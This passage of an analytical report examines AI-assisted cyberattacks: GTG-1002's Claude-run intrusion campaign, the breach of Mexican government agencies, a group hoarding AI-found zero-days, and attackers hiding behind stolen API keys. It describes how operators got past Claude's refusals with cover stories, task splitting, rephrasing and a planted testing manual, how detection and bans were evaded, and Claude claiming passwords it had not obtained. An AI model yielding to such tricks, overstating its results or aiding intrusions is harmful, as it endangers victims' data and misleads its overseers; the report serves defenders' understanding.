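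GTG-1002 mainly discovered a way to organise attacks. The group learned that Claude could run known techniques against many targets at once if software supplied the plan. The group used mostly open-source tools, and Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December 2025 that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The operators also learned that they had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

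The operators hid their purpose from Claude by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. The framework helped them do this by giving each copy of Claude a task that looked reasonable, without revealing the whole attack. According to Graham, the group used its own sophisticated network infrastructure to hide from Anthropic.

The targets could also see less than in an ordinary attack. Rob Lee argues in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that the early stages took place inside Anthropic's systems, where the targets' security teams could not watch them. This is true of planning an attack and writing its code. But Claude also scanned the targets' networks, which can leave traces that a security team might notice, so Lee overstates his case by including reconnaissance among the hidden stages.

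It is somewhat surprising that a state intelligence operation used an American company's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected such a group to build something private, since Anthropic was likely to detect it. She suggested that the hackers wanted publicity, to show Washington what they could do. But a group that wanted attention had little reason to disguise its connections and lie to Claude. It may simply have found Claude better than its alternatives. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a spy also has reason to use a method heavily if it is unlikely to last.

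The group avoided detection for a while by hiding the purpose of each job, but the unusual volume of its requests eventually exposed it. At its peak, the framework made thousands of requests, often several per second, and Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that one of several automatic systems had prompted an immediate human investigation. He did not say which one, but the systems include classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which search for telltale patterns in files or text.

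Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. The usage logs helped Anthropic identify who was responsible. Klein said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic also found overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, though Klein would not reveal all the evidence.

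The November report does not say when the misuse began, but Graham testified that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the "first confirmed offensive activity". Lee considers this fast for such a complex case, but long enough for an automated attacker to do a great deal. The group must have built its framework beforehand, and if it tested the framework on Claude, the misuse began before the first confirmed attack and detection took longer than Graham's figure indicates.

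Anthropic has not said publicly when that first attack took place, when the group opened its accounts or when it lost the last of them. Outsiders also do not know how long the group remained inside its victims' networks. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to those networks to other teams for longer operations, so banning the accounts may not have ended the intrusions.

### What Anthropic published and what it held back

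Anthropic disclosed the case on 13 November 2025, about two months after detecting it. In its summary, Anthropic first wrote that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second. It corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second, but the original figure still appeared in Lee's article on the December hearing.

A more serious complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, said the report offered nothing defenders could act on, and that security products could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still did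 not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had stepped in. She wanted more detail, including prompts, code samples and failures.

Yet the report did describe the attackers' approach, including how the framework divided the work, what kinds of tools it connected to Claude, where people made the decisions and what story the operators told. A capable hacker could have learned something from this description, but a company could not have used it to search its own network for GTG-1002. Publishing the prompts and code, as Easterly wanted, would have helped researchers judge Anthropic's claims but might also have made the attack easier to copy.

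Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to give them to the general public. Graham said the recipients included other frontier AI developers. Private sharing may keep the attackers from learning which of their traces Anthropic has found, but it leaves out organisations without such an agreement. Anthropic's September 2026 report does publish indicators, including internet addresses and domains, for several groups.

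Anthropic argued that going public would help companies, governments and researchers strengthen their defences. It expected many more attackers to adopt the techniques, which it thought made sharing information and improving detection more urgent. By September 2026, it was also describing disclosure as a responsibility. The argument about defences is a good reason to warn people that a coding agent can attack many organisations at once, but a weaker reason to publish the cover story and the structure of the framework. Other AI developers needed to know those details, but Anthropic could tell them privately.

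### How the method spread

Anthropic's prediction came true within a year. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the cyber operations in the report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just answering questions. People still usually chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

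GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It went further than GTG-1002 by using AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if they had, to change and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. The operators intervened mostly to adjust the agents' instructions. Defenders had traditionally slowed spies down by learning to recognise their tools, which forced the spies to spend time making new ones.

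Some of the later attackers may have copied GTG-1002. The November report was widely publicised, explained the general design and came out before Anthropic disrupted the operations described in its September report. But this order of events is only weak evidence of copying. Anthropic does not say that any later actor had read the November report or used its wording, and it found no connection between the groups it described.

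They could also have reached the idea independently. GTG-2002 was already using Claude Code to break into networks before GTG-1002 became public, although with much more human direction. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework that used a version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. Programmers were also learning to divide long jobs among several AI agents, and a hacker could do the same with an intrusion. The later operations shared some features with GTG-1002, such as agents working in parallel and people approving the main steps, but these are general enough that different groups could have arrived at them separately.

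There is better evidence for the influence of public tools. Anthropic says that GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, and GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, used publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI. Several operations in the report ran on these frameworks or on modified versions. The frameworks provide much of the structure that GTG-1002 had to build. Klein had called building the framework the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation, so a free substitute removed the main obstacle. Public tools can't explain every case, though. Anthropic says that other groups developed their own frameworks, and GTG-20006 relied on customised workflows.

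Public tools and independent discovery therefore probably account for more of the spread than copying from Anthropic's report. To settle this, investigators would need to know when each group started building its system and what it had read or downloaded. Some of the apparent spread may also come from better detection. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks early, so it was more likely to notice the next group that worked the same way.

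## The breach of Mexican government agencies, uncovered by an outside firm

In the winter of 2025–26, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into Mexican government networks and copy huge numbers of personal records. The case became public through Gambit Security, a young Israeli company, unlike GTG-1002, which Anthropic had found in its own records. Gambit found the attacker's conversations with Claude publicly accessible online while testing new ways to watch hackers, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2026).

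Gambit announced its discovery in February 2026 and published a full technical report in April. The company launched publicly and announced $61 million in funding at the same time as the discovery, so it had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic. But two other security firms have examined some of the evidence. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) is based on files from the attacker's server, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files from the investigation of an attack on a water utility.

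### From the first intrusion to the full report

The attacker was preparing by November 2025, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which summarises Gambit's technical report. Before attacking anyone, the attacker organised the project, wrote prompts and drew up patterns of approved commands. Logs that Oasis Security found on the server show that the intrusions began on 27 December. The attacker targeted the tax authority first and entered the water utility in January.

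Sources disagree about how long the campaign lasted. Bloomberg's February story put it at roughly a month, and an AI-generated entry in OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) dates the thefts to December and January. According to Gambit's April report, the campaign ran until mid-February, or about seven weeks. This longer estimate rests on fuller evidence, because by April Gambit had reconstructed the campaign from individual prompts, commands and scripts. Both estimates could be right if the attacker used Claude for only part of the campaign. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* says the attackers used Claude for about a month, but it may be repeating the earlier estimate.

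The end date is less certain than the start, because mid-February may be when the attacker stopped or just when the recovered records stop.

Dragos says Gambit recovered the material in late February. Gambit's first blog post appeared on 24 February, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions*, and Bloomberg's story came out the next day. By then, both developers had banned the attacker's accounts. If Dragos's date is right, Gambit must have found the material, alerted the developers and gone public within days. The news coverage doesn't give dates for the alert or the bans.

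Gambit published the full report on 10 April. It had waited to give the victims more time to respond, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

### What the attacker took and what Mexican officials denied

An early count of the victims included ten government agencies and a financial institution. Gambit's April report lists nine public bodies, and SOCRadar gives the losses for each.

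| Organisation | What the attacker reportedly obtained |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records, access to 305 servers |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records, thousands of employee credentials |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims, control of the state's virtual servers |
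| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records, with tens of millions more thought to be within reach |
| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 accounts with readable passwords |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 bid records |
| Tamaulipas state government | Access to the system that manages user accounts |
| Mexico City health department | Access to an email server |

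These figures count records, so they don't show how many people were affected. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the tax authority's 195 million records must include companies, dead people or duplicates. It is also unclear how much the attacker copied. SOCRadar describes the 195 million records as stolen, but Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* says the hacker accessed them. The attacker could have copied far fewer records than they accessed, because they also built a tool for looking up taxpayers directly in the authority's live systems.

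The attacker used real data from those systems to produce false tax certificates. Miranda (2026), in *USMCA in the age of AI*, says that the attacker could not forge the digital seal, but that the certificates looked genuine to anyone who did not check the seal. Gambit thought the attacker wanted government employees' identities, but in February it did not know whether the attacker had used any.

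Mexico's electoral institute said it had not identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's government said only federal networks had been affected, and SC Media reported that the tax authority had dismissed the claim of a breach. As of March, Mexican authorities had not publicly confirmed the attack.

The electoral institute may have denied a breach that it had failed to notice. Jalisco's denial is harder to reconcile with Gambit's findings, which include hidden software on the systems of 20 state agencies. Oasis Security found civil registry files, passwords and data dumps on the attacker's server, so it is hard to believe that there was no breach. But Oasis's list of targets does not name Jalisco or the electoral institute, and the evidence against their denials comes mainly from Gambit.

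Two official statements from December may not refer to this case. The federal government said it was investigating breaches at various public institutions, but if the intrusions began on 27 December, it can have meant them only if it made the statement in the last few days of the month. The tax authority denied a breach in late December, but Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025) shows that it was responding to a different claim, that 120,000 digital receipts had been taken from its invoicing app.

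### The models' part in the attack

The attacker told Claude that the work was part of a bug bounty. When the attacker added rules about deleting logs and hiding the command history, Claude replied that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions" and asked for proof of authorisation. The attacker's attempt to hide from the victims had made the purpose of the work more obvious to the model.

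According to Miranda, the attacker stopped arguing three minutes later and got past this objection by giving Claude a long manual on security testing to keep among its standing instructions, where it would affect later sessions too. GTG-2002 had also relied on a file of standing instructions. About 40 minutes after the first refusal, the attacker was running code on one of the tax authority's servers. Much of that time seems to have gone into writing and correcting the attack code, although Live Science presents the 40 minutes as the time it took to get past Claude's safeguards.

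Gambit found that throughout the campaign, Claude questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for evidence of permission and declined to make certain tools. When the attacker rephrased the requests, Claude often helped. The refusals may have slowed the attacker, but they did not prevent the breach.

Gambit recovered 1,088 prompts, which led Claude to execute 5,317 commands over 34 sessions on the victims' systems. Gambit estimated that Claude generated and ran about 75% of the commands sent to those systems. The recovered files also included more than 400 attack scripts and 20 programs for exploiting 20 known software flaws. The attacker broke into several of the organisations manually, without Claude, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

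The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mainly to understand what was on the breached servers. A 17,550-line program collected data such as settings, running processes and credentials from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers, then sent it to the model through the API. GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 reports, which the attacker used to plan further work with Claude. This was probably a great help, because one person could not have read through so many servers in a few weeks. Gambit's leaders said in March that a small group, probably fewer than five people, was responsible, but the April report describes a single operator.

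While exploring the water utility's office network, Claude found a server that connected the office to the industrial equipment. The attacker had apparently not been looking for such a server. Claude identified it as a valuable target, read the manufacturer's documentation, put together a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the equipment.

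Dragos concluded that the models had supplied no new techniques. They had applied well-known ones quickly and had helped someone with little apparent knowledge of industrial systems find a way towards those systems. Miranda judges that the attacker had an intermediate knowledge of security, and the attacker once asked Claude for "a Python or something like that". The attacker had therefore found much the same capability for misuse as GTG-1002, but was a less capable user.

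### What Anthropic and OpenAI said they had seen

An Anthropic representative told Bloomberg that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The representative said the hacker had kept trying to jailbreak Claude until an attempt worked, and that Claude still refused some requests during the attacks. Anthropic uses such examples in training. It also said that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, had probes that could disrupt such misuse.

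Anthropic's description of the conversations broadly agrees with Gambit's. It leaves out when the company first noticed the accounts, whether any alert had been triggered before Gambit got in touch, and how many accounts there were.

OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. It also thanked Gambit for getting in touch. The claim that its tools refused is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports that GPT-4.1 produced from stolen data. OpenAI may have been talking about other requests, since Gambit also found that the attacker had asked ChatGPT how to move through networks and how likely the operation was to be detected. GPT-4.1 may have had no reason to refuse to summarise a server's settings, which is ordinary work for a system administrator.

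OpenAI may also have had incomplete records when it made the statement, because it usually keeps API logs for only 30 days. If Gambit contacted OpenAI in late February, the logs from December and most of January might already have been deleted, leaving Gambit with a better record of that period than OpenAI had.

Neither developer seems to have published its own account at the time. After the April report, VPNCentral's writer searched both companies' websites for a post about the case and found none.

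### Had the developers missed it?

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic did not know about the attack until Gambit reported it. Anthropic's representative said that the company investigated Gambit's claims and then issued the bans, which is the order one would expect if Gambit's message had started the investigation. The attacker also kept using Claude over many sessions, although Claude had pointed out signs of an illegal attack in one of the first. If an investigator had read that conversation in December, Anthropic would presumably have closed the account before most of the thefts.

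A refusal by the model doesn't necessarily alert the company's staff, however. Claude refuses many requests from people with legitimate jobs in security, and Anthropic can't have a person read every such conversation. The public statements also don't rule out that Anthropic knew something before Gambit got in touch. Its automatic systems might have flagged the account without anyone acting in time, staff might have banned some accounts while the attacker moved to others, or the company might already have been watching the attacker.

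If Anthropic first learned of the attack from Gambit, it took about eight weeks to detect it, from 27 December to late February. The delay would be longer if the attacker used Claude during the preparations in November. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 within two weeks of that group's first confirmed attack, and the group's far heavier use may explain much of the difference. The recovered logs of the Mexican case average about 22 prompts and 106 commands a day over seven weeks. A programmer using Claude Code could easily produce that much in a normal workday, so an alarm based on volume would probably not have gone off.

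Without the exposed logs, the public would almost certainly not have learned about the models' part in the attack. The agencies might have found the intrusions, but their systems would have recorded only the commands, with little to show whether a person or a model had written them. Anthropic and OpenAI had a better chance of discovering the models' part, because the attacker's requests had passed through their systems. Anthropic's threat hunters might later have found conversations about breaking into a tax authority, if the company still had them. We can't tell how likely that was, but nothing made public shows that either developer was close to finding the attacker without outside help.

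Gambit's discovery also depended on an unusual mistake. The attacker had lied to Claude and worked to remove traces from the victims' computers, but left a record of nearly everything on a publicly accessible server. A more careful attacker could have run the same campaign and kept the conversations private. Outside firms that look for exposed servers will mostly find careless attackers, so the case can't show how many other attackers the developers have missed.

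The bans may not have stopped this attacker for long. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed a series of intrusions in Mexico and Ecuador. It found that someone had set up a new security certificate at the internet address Oasis Security had examined on 27 February 2026, two days after Bloomberg's story. Similar certificates appeared on another server in April and June, and the targets included Mexican federal ministries and water utilities. Unit 42 connects this activity with Gambit's case but does not say outright that the same person was responsible, and a rented internet address can later be used by someone else.

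The later server ran NextChat, a free program that lets a user switch between models from different companies and stores prompts on the user's own machine. If the same operator ran both servers, a ban by one developer would have hindered them less than before. But the operator had left this server open to the internet too, so Unit 42 could see the prompt history.

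## A group that built a private stock of software exploits

The attacker in Mexico built tools for software flaws that were already public. A group in China, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, used Claude to look for unreported flaws and kept what it found. It was building a collection of exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something like run commands on another person's computer.

### The operators in Changsha

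Anthropic believes the operators lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One of them had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another, QiAnXin.

The group targeted about 50 organisations. It copied student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

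Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but does not name a government client. The group examined foreign government networks and collected military publications, which would interest a state. But the operators worked hands-on only against victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. They may have been contractors, or students building a record to show employers.

The group mainly looked for flaws in a major security product, of a kind that organisations use to detect intruders. It also looked for flaws in network appliances, devices that manage or protect a network's traffic. Claude agents studied the appliances' software, suggested possible flaws and wrote code to exploit them. They tested the code on copies in the group's own lab and revised it until it worked. The finished exploit went into what Anthropic calls the operator's "private exploit portfolio".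 Some of this research continued while the operators were away.

One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. Some of these may not have been real flaws, because the quality of AI-assisted bug reports varies widely. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in the search for software flaws, gives confirmation rates from about 5% for the reports that the curl project received in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL. The group's lab tests would have caught many mistakes, but Anthropic does not say how many exploits reached the portfolio.

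It is also unclear whether the group ever used its zero-days. It tried to break into the same families of appliances at government organisations in several countries, but it also checked targets for known flaws, and Anthropic does not say which kind of flaw it used in those attempts.

### The flaws and the method as separate secrets

GTG-10007 had to hide the flaws from the products' makers, who would have fixed them, and hide its use of Claude from Anthropic.

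By then, the general idea of using AI to find flaws was public. Google had reported in 2024 that its Big Sleep agent was finding zero-days in real software. Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025 AI agents could find, confirm and fix real flaws without human help. The misuse capability in this case was narrower. The group knew that commercially available Claude models would do this work for people who were also breaking into networks.

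Using a hosted model made it harder for GTG-10007 to keep the flaws secret. A human researcher can keep a discovery on one computer, but the group's requests passed through Anthropic's systems, so Anthropic may have had a record of some flaws before the products' makers knew of them. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring. In its description of the case, Anthropic does not mention warning the makers, although it says it generally shared intelligence with industry partners where appropriate.

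The group presumably kept its exploits after the ban, so it matters whether anyone warned the makers of the affected products. In September 2026, Anthropic told the public about the method but did not identify the products or the flaws. That was sensible if the makers had not finished their fixes, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the exploits still work.

### How long flaws stayed secret before AI

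The best-known figures come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a source they call BUSBY. More than half of the underlying flaws were still unknown to the public in March 2016. To estimate how long the flaws stayed secret, they used survival analysis, which can account for flaws that were still secret when the study ended.

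The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after the flaw's discovery, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted no more than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. No characteristic of a flaw reliably predicted how long its exploit would last. But exploits the source had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people knew about them.

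Ablon and Bogart also estimated that other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stock in a typical year, less than 1% over 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years. They suggested that the figures were low partly because people looking for flaws to exploit use different techniques from people looking for flaws to report, and so find different flaws.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government hoarding mostly worry that a rival will find the same flaw and keep it secret too. The true rate of rediscovery by rivals could be higher or lower than 5.7%. The sample was also small and possibly unusual.

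Exploits that attackers actually use seem to have shorter lives. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) describe a study, first presented in 2012, of data from 11 million computers with Symantec security software. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched old download records to see whether any of those files had appeared before the flaw became public.

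They found 18 such flaws. Nobody had previously known that 11 of them were attacked before disclosure. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Fifteen of the flaws were each used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers, so most of the attackers were probably choosing their targets. But the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without detection, so even heavy use did not always expose an attacker quickly.

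These averages are probably too low, because the download records began in February 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier. The method also missed about eight known zero-days a year, including many used in attacks through websites. The 312 days are counted from the first attack, while RAND's 6.9 years are counted from the discovery of the flaw, so the difference between them does not show how much using a flaw in attacks shortens the time it stays secret.

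### Duplicate discoveries in 2026

If many people point similar models at the same code, they should find many of the same flaws. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, saw this happen in early 2026. Willy Tarreau, whom Willison (2026) quotes, said that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and was now getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. The list was also getting duplicate reports every day, in which different people had found the same bug. Tarreau said this had never happened before.

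In May 2026, the Linux kernel's documentation warned that several researchers tend to find the same AI-discovered bugs at once, "often on the same day", according to Slashdot. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. He was arguing against handling them on a private list, but the same reasoning suggests that a group's private stock of exploits may not stay secret, since others could find the same bugs with AI.

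Public records suggest that old bugs in a secret stock are also at risk of discovery. Lbath and colleagues found that reports of serious bugs that had been in the code for at least ten years were 6 to 11 times as frequent in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Outside the Linux kernel, though, the bug's age is known for only 2% to 3% of records. Few records name the tool that found the bug, so it is uncertain how much of the increase comes from AI.

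More people are also finding flaws. Public records from the first ten months of 2026 credit 10,326 different finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people who had never received one. A hoarder therefore has more competitors, many presumably using the same few models.

It is harder to show that attackers have lost zero-days as a result. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding flaws. Relative to Chinese firms without access, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and the share of their flaws that attackers were already exploiting at publication fell by about 70%.

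The share fell because the firms published many more flaws that attackers had not been using. The number of zero-days in the firms' products did not change, so the lower share is not evidence of a large loss for attackers. Mosk thinks an effect on the number of zero-days might take longer to appear, because attackers had probably developed, before the project began, most of the ones they used between April and September 2026. The firms also had only about four zero-days a month, so even a big drop would be hard to detect.

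Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks. Of the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026, 23.4% were attacked on or before the day they were published, compared with 28.9% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues used a US government catalogue and found a share between 24% and 30% every year since 2022, with no trend. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people are rediscovering flaws faster, but weak evidence that attackers have fewer secret flaws to use.

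### Rediscovery and the case for hoarding

Suppose that each flaw in a stock has the same chance *r* of becoming public in any year because somebody else finds it. If the stock starts with *n* flaws, the expected number still secret after *t* years is

*n*(1 − *r*)^*t*.

RAND's estimate gives *r* = 5.7%. If AI had raised the underlying risk by the same factor as the reporting of old, serious bugs, between 6 and 11 times, *r* would be roughly 30% to 48%. This is only an illustration, because the RAND figure comes from an earlier period and exploit developers may still look for different flaws from everyone else. For a stock of 12 flaws, the results are:

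| Yearly chance that others find and disclose a flaw | Still secret after one year | Still secret after five years | Time until half are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 11.3 | 8.9 | 11.8 years |
| 30% | 8.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 years |
| 48% | 6.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 years |

A state that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. At the RAND rate, there is a 16% chance that others will find and disclose a given flaw within three years, and a government might accept that risk in return for the intelligence. At 30% a year, the chance is 66%, and the government would probably do better to tell the software's maker. A criminal has no duty to the public but still loses income when a flaw becomes known, which means a higher *h* in the earlier payoff model.

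Rediscovery helps only when the finder reports the flaw and the maker fixes it. Many makers are struggling to keep up. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard mentions many confirmed bugs that the company has not yet reported to maintainers because it lacks the capacity. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli and Errico (2026) expect the capacity to review and release fixes to become the scarce resource. A hoarded flaw may therefore remain exploitable for months after several other people have found it.

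A hoarder can also replace the flaws it loses. If six of its 12 flaws become public in a year, a workflow that produces a dozen candidates a month might replace them within weeks. When flaws are easy to find, each one becomes less valuable, and continued access to a capable model becomes more valuable. Bans also become more effective. At the RAND rate, a banned group would still have half of its secret flaws after almost 12 years, but at 48% a year, it would be down to half after about 13 months.

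However, a banned group may be able to continue its work with a downloaded model. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which the downloadable GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 came out only four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview.

Using a hosted model may also spread the secret through training. In May 2026, a participant on an Openwall (2026) mailing list said that AI companies train their models on users' prompts and results, which could help later users find the same flaws. The extent of this training depends on the service and the type of account, and the participant did not know how long the effect would take. But because of the possibility, they were tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered with an AI model.

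### An AI-developed exploit found on the attackers' side

Google learned of another secret exploit by examining criminals' tools. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several prominent cybercriminals were planning to use it against many victims. Google told the maker of the affected software and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack.

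The exploit was a short program that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. An attacker still needed a valid username and password. The flaw was a logic error. A developer had added an exception that relied on something unsafe to trust. Traditional automated tools look mainly for crashes and unsafe data handling, so they tend to miss such errors. A language model can detect from the code that the exception contradicts the code's purpose.

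Google was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit was full of explanatory comments, had a textbook style and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that it helped find the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google also argued that models are good at finding this kind of flaw, which makes it plausible that a model helped find this one but doesn't prove it.

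Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, and it did not name another, so the developer of whichever model they used may never have found the relevant conversations, if it had any record of them. The maker of the tool learned of the flaw, but there is no public sign that the model's developer learned of the misuse. With GTG-10007, the developer learned of the misuse, but it is unclear whether the makers of the products did.

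Google's investigators also saw state-linked groups using Gemini for similar research. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Other attackers were experimenting with a public collection of more than 85,000 flaws reported to WooYun, a Chinese bug bounty platform, between 2010 and 2016. They used these reports to help a model look for new flaws, which they did not intend to disclose.

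### China's reporting rules and who learns of a flaw

People who find a software flaw usually tell the maker privately and allow a fixed period, often 90 days, for a fix before publishing the details. According to Mosk, China's 2021 rules require Chinese firms to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and restrict sharing them with foreign organisations. Some flaws appear only in China's national database, which publishes them in irregular batches.

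The ministry may therefore learn of a flaw well before foreign users of the product do, if they learn of it at all. The Chinese government could then use the flaw while others are still exposed, although Mosk presents no evidence that it does.

The rules could also complicate the response to a case like GTG-10007. Anthropic has not said who made the products that the group studied. If the maker was Chinese and Anthropic warned it, the maker would have to tell the ministry. The warning could lead to a fix that protects all the product's users, but it might also reveal the flaw to a government that did not already know about it. If the maker was foreign, Anthropic could warn it without triggering that duty to report. In both cases, the ministry would have learned nothing through the rules as long as the group kept quiet, unless the operators were already working for the state.

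Finders outside China have more freedom, because they can publish a flaw in a Chinese product through an independent organisation without the maker's cooperation. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened its control of disclosure after Project Glasswing began and found none. Chinese firms published more flaws in their own products than before, and independent researchers were credited more often with finding flaws in Chinese products.

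## Attackers who worked through stolen accounts

Anthropic responded to the group in Changsha by banning its accounts. A ban is less effective against attackers who use other people's accounts, usually by stealing an API key. The ban may cut off the key's owner while the thief moves on to another key.

### How a stolen key hides its user

Anyone who has a customer's API key can use the account. The service checks the credentials on each request and records the usage under the matching account, as Hou, Wang and colleagues explain in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026). A thief's requests therefore appear in the developer's records alongside the owner's.

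How well this hides the thief depends on who owns the account. Requests for help breaking into a company would stand out in a hotel booking chatbot's traffic, but less so in a security firm's. The thief also benefits from any privacy arrangement the owner has made. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen keys, Microsoft normally stores prompts and answers on its Azure OpenAI service for up to 30 days, but stores none for customers it has approved to switch off abuse monitoring.

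Anthropic says that a thief can resell stolen credentials, use them to run attacks with computing power that someone else pays for, and hide their identity, because the developer's records point to the credentials' owner.

However, heavy use can alert an account's owner to the theft. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a company whose account was charged that amount in 48 hours. But the warning may come late. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a member of the family that runs a Brazilian tyre shop described a $14,000 bill and said the billing data had taken ten hours to appear.

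Anthropic says that the stolen access sold by fraudulent resellers most commonly comes from keys that customers accidentally left in public code, phone apps, websites or containers (packages of ready-to-run software). *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites research on public code which found that many leaked secrets, such as keys, were still valid long after they were posted.

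Other thieves trick account owners. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole the customers' Anthropic credentials. It then sold the credentials to other resellers. Anthropic also describes fake AI services whose malware stayed on the victim's computer and sent the thief any new login. Resetting an account would not protect these victims for long unless they also removed the malware.

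### A hacktivist who used many keys at once

In the spring of 2026, the French-speaking hacktivist GTG-50029 used Claude against European political parties, media, think tanks and the software companies that served them. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist had built a program that looked for exposed keys in public containers, checked that they worked, and rotated between them so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

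The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. The stolen data totaled an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes and included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Claude also helped the hacktivist develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The exploit worked against at least four sites.

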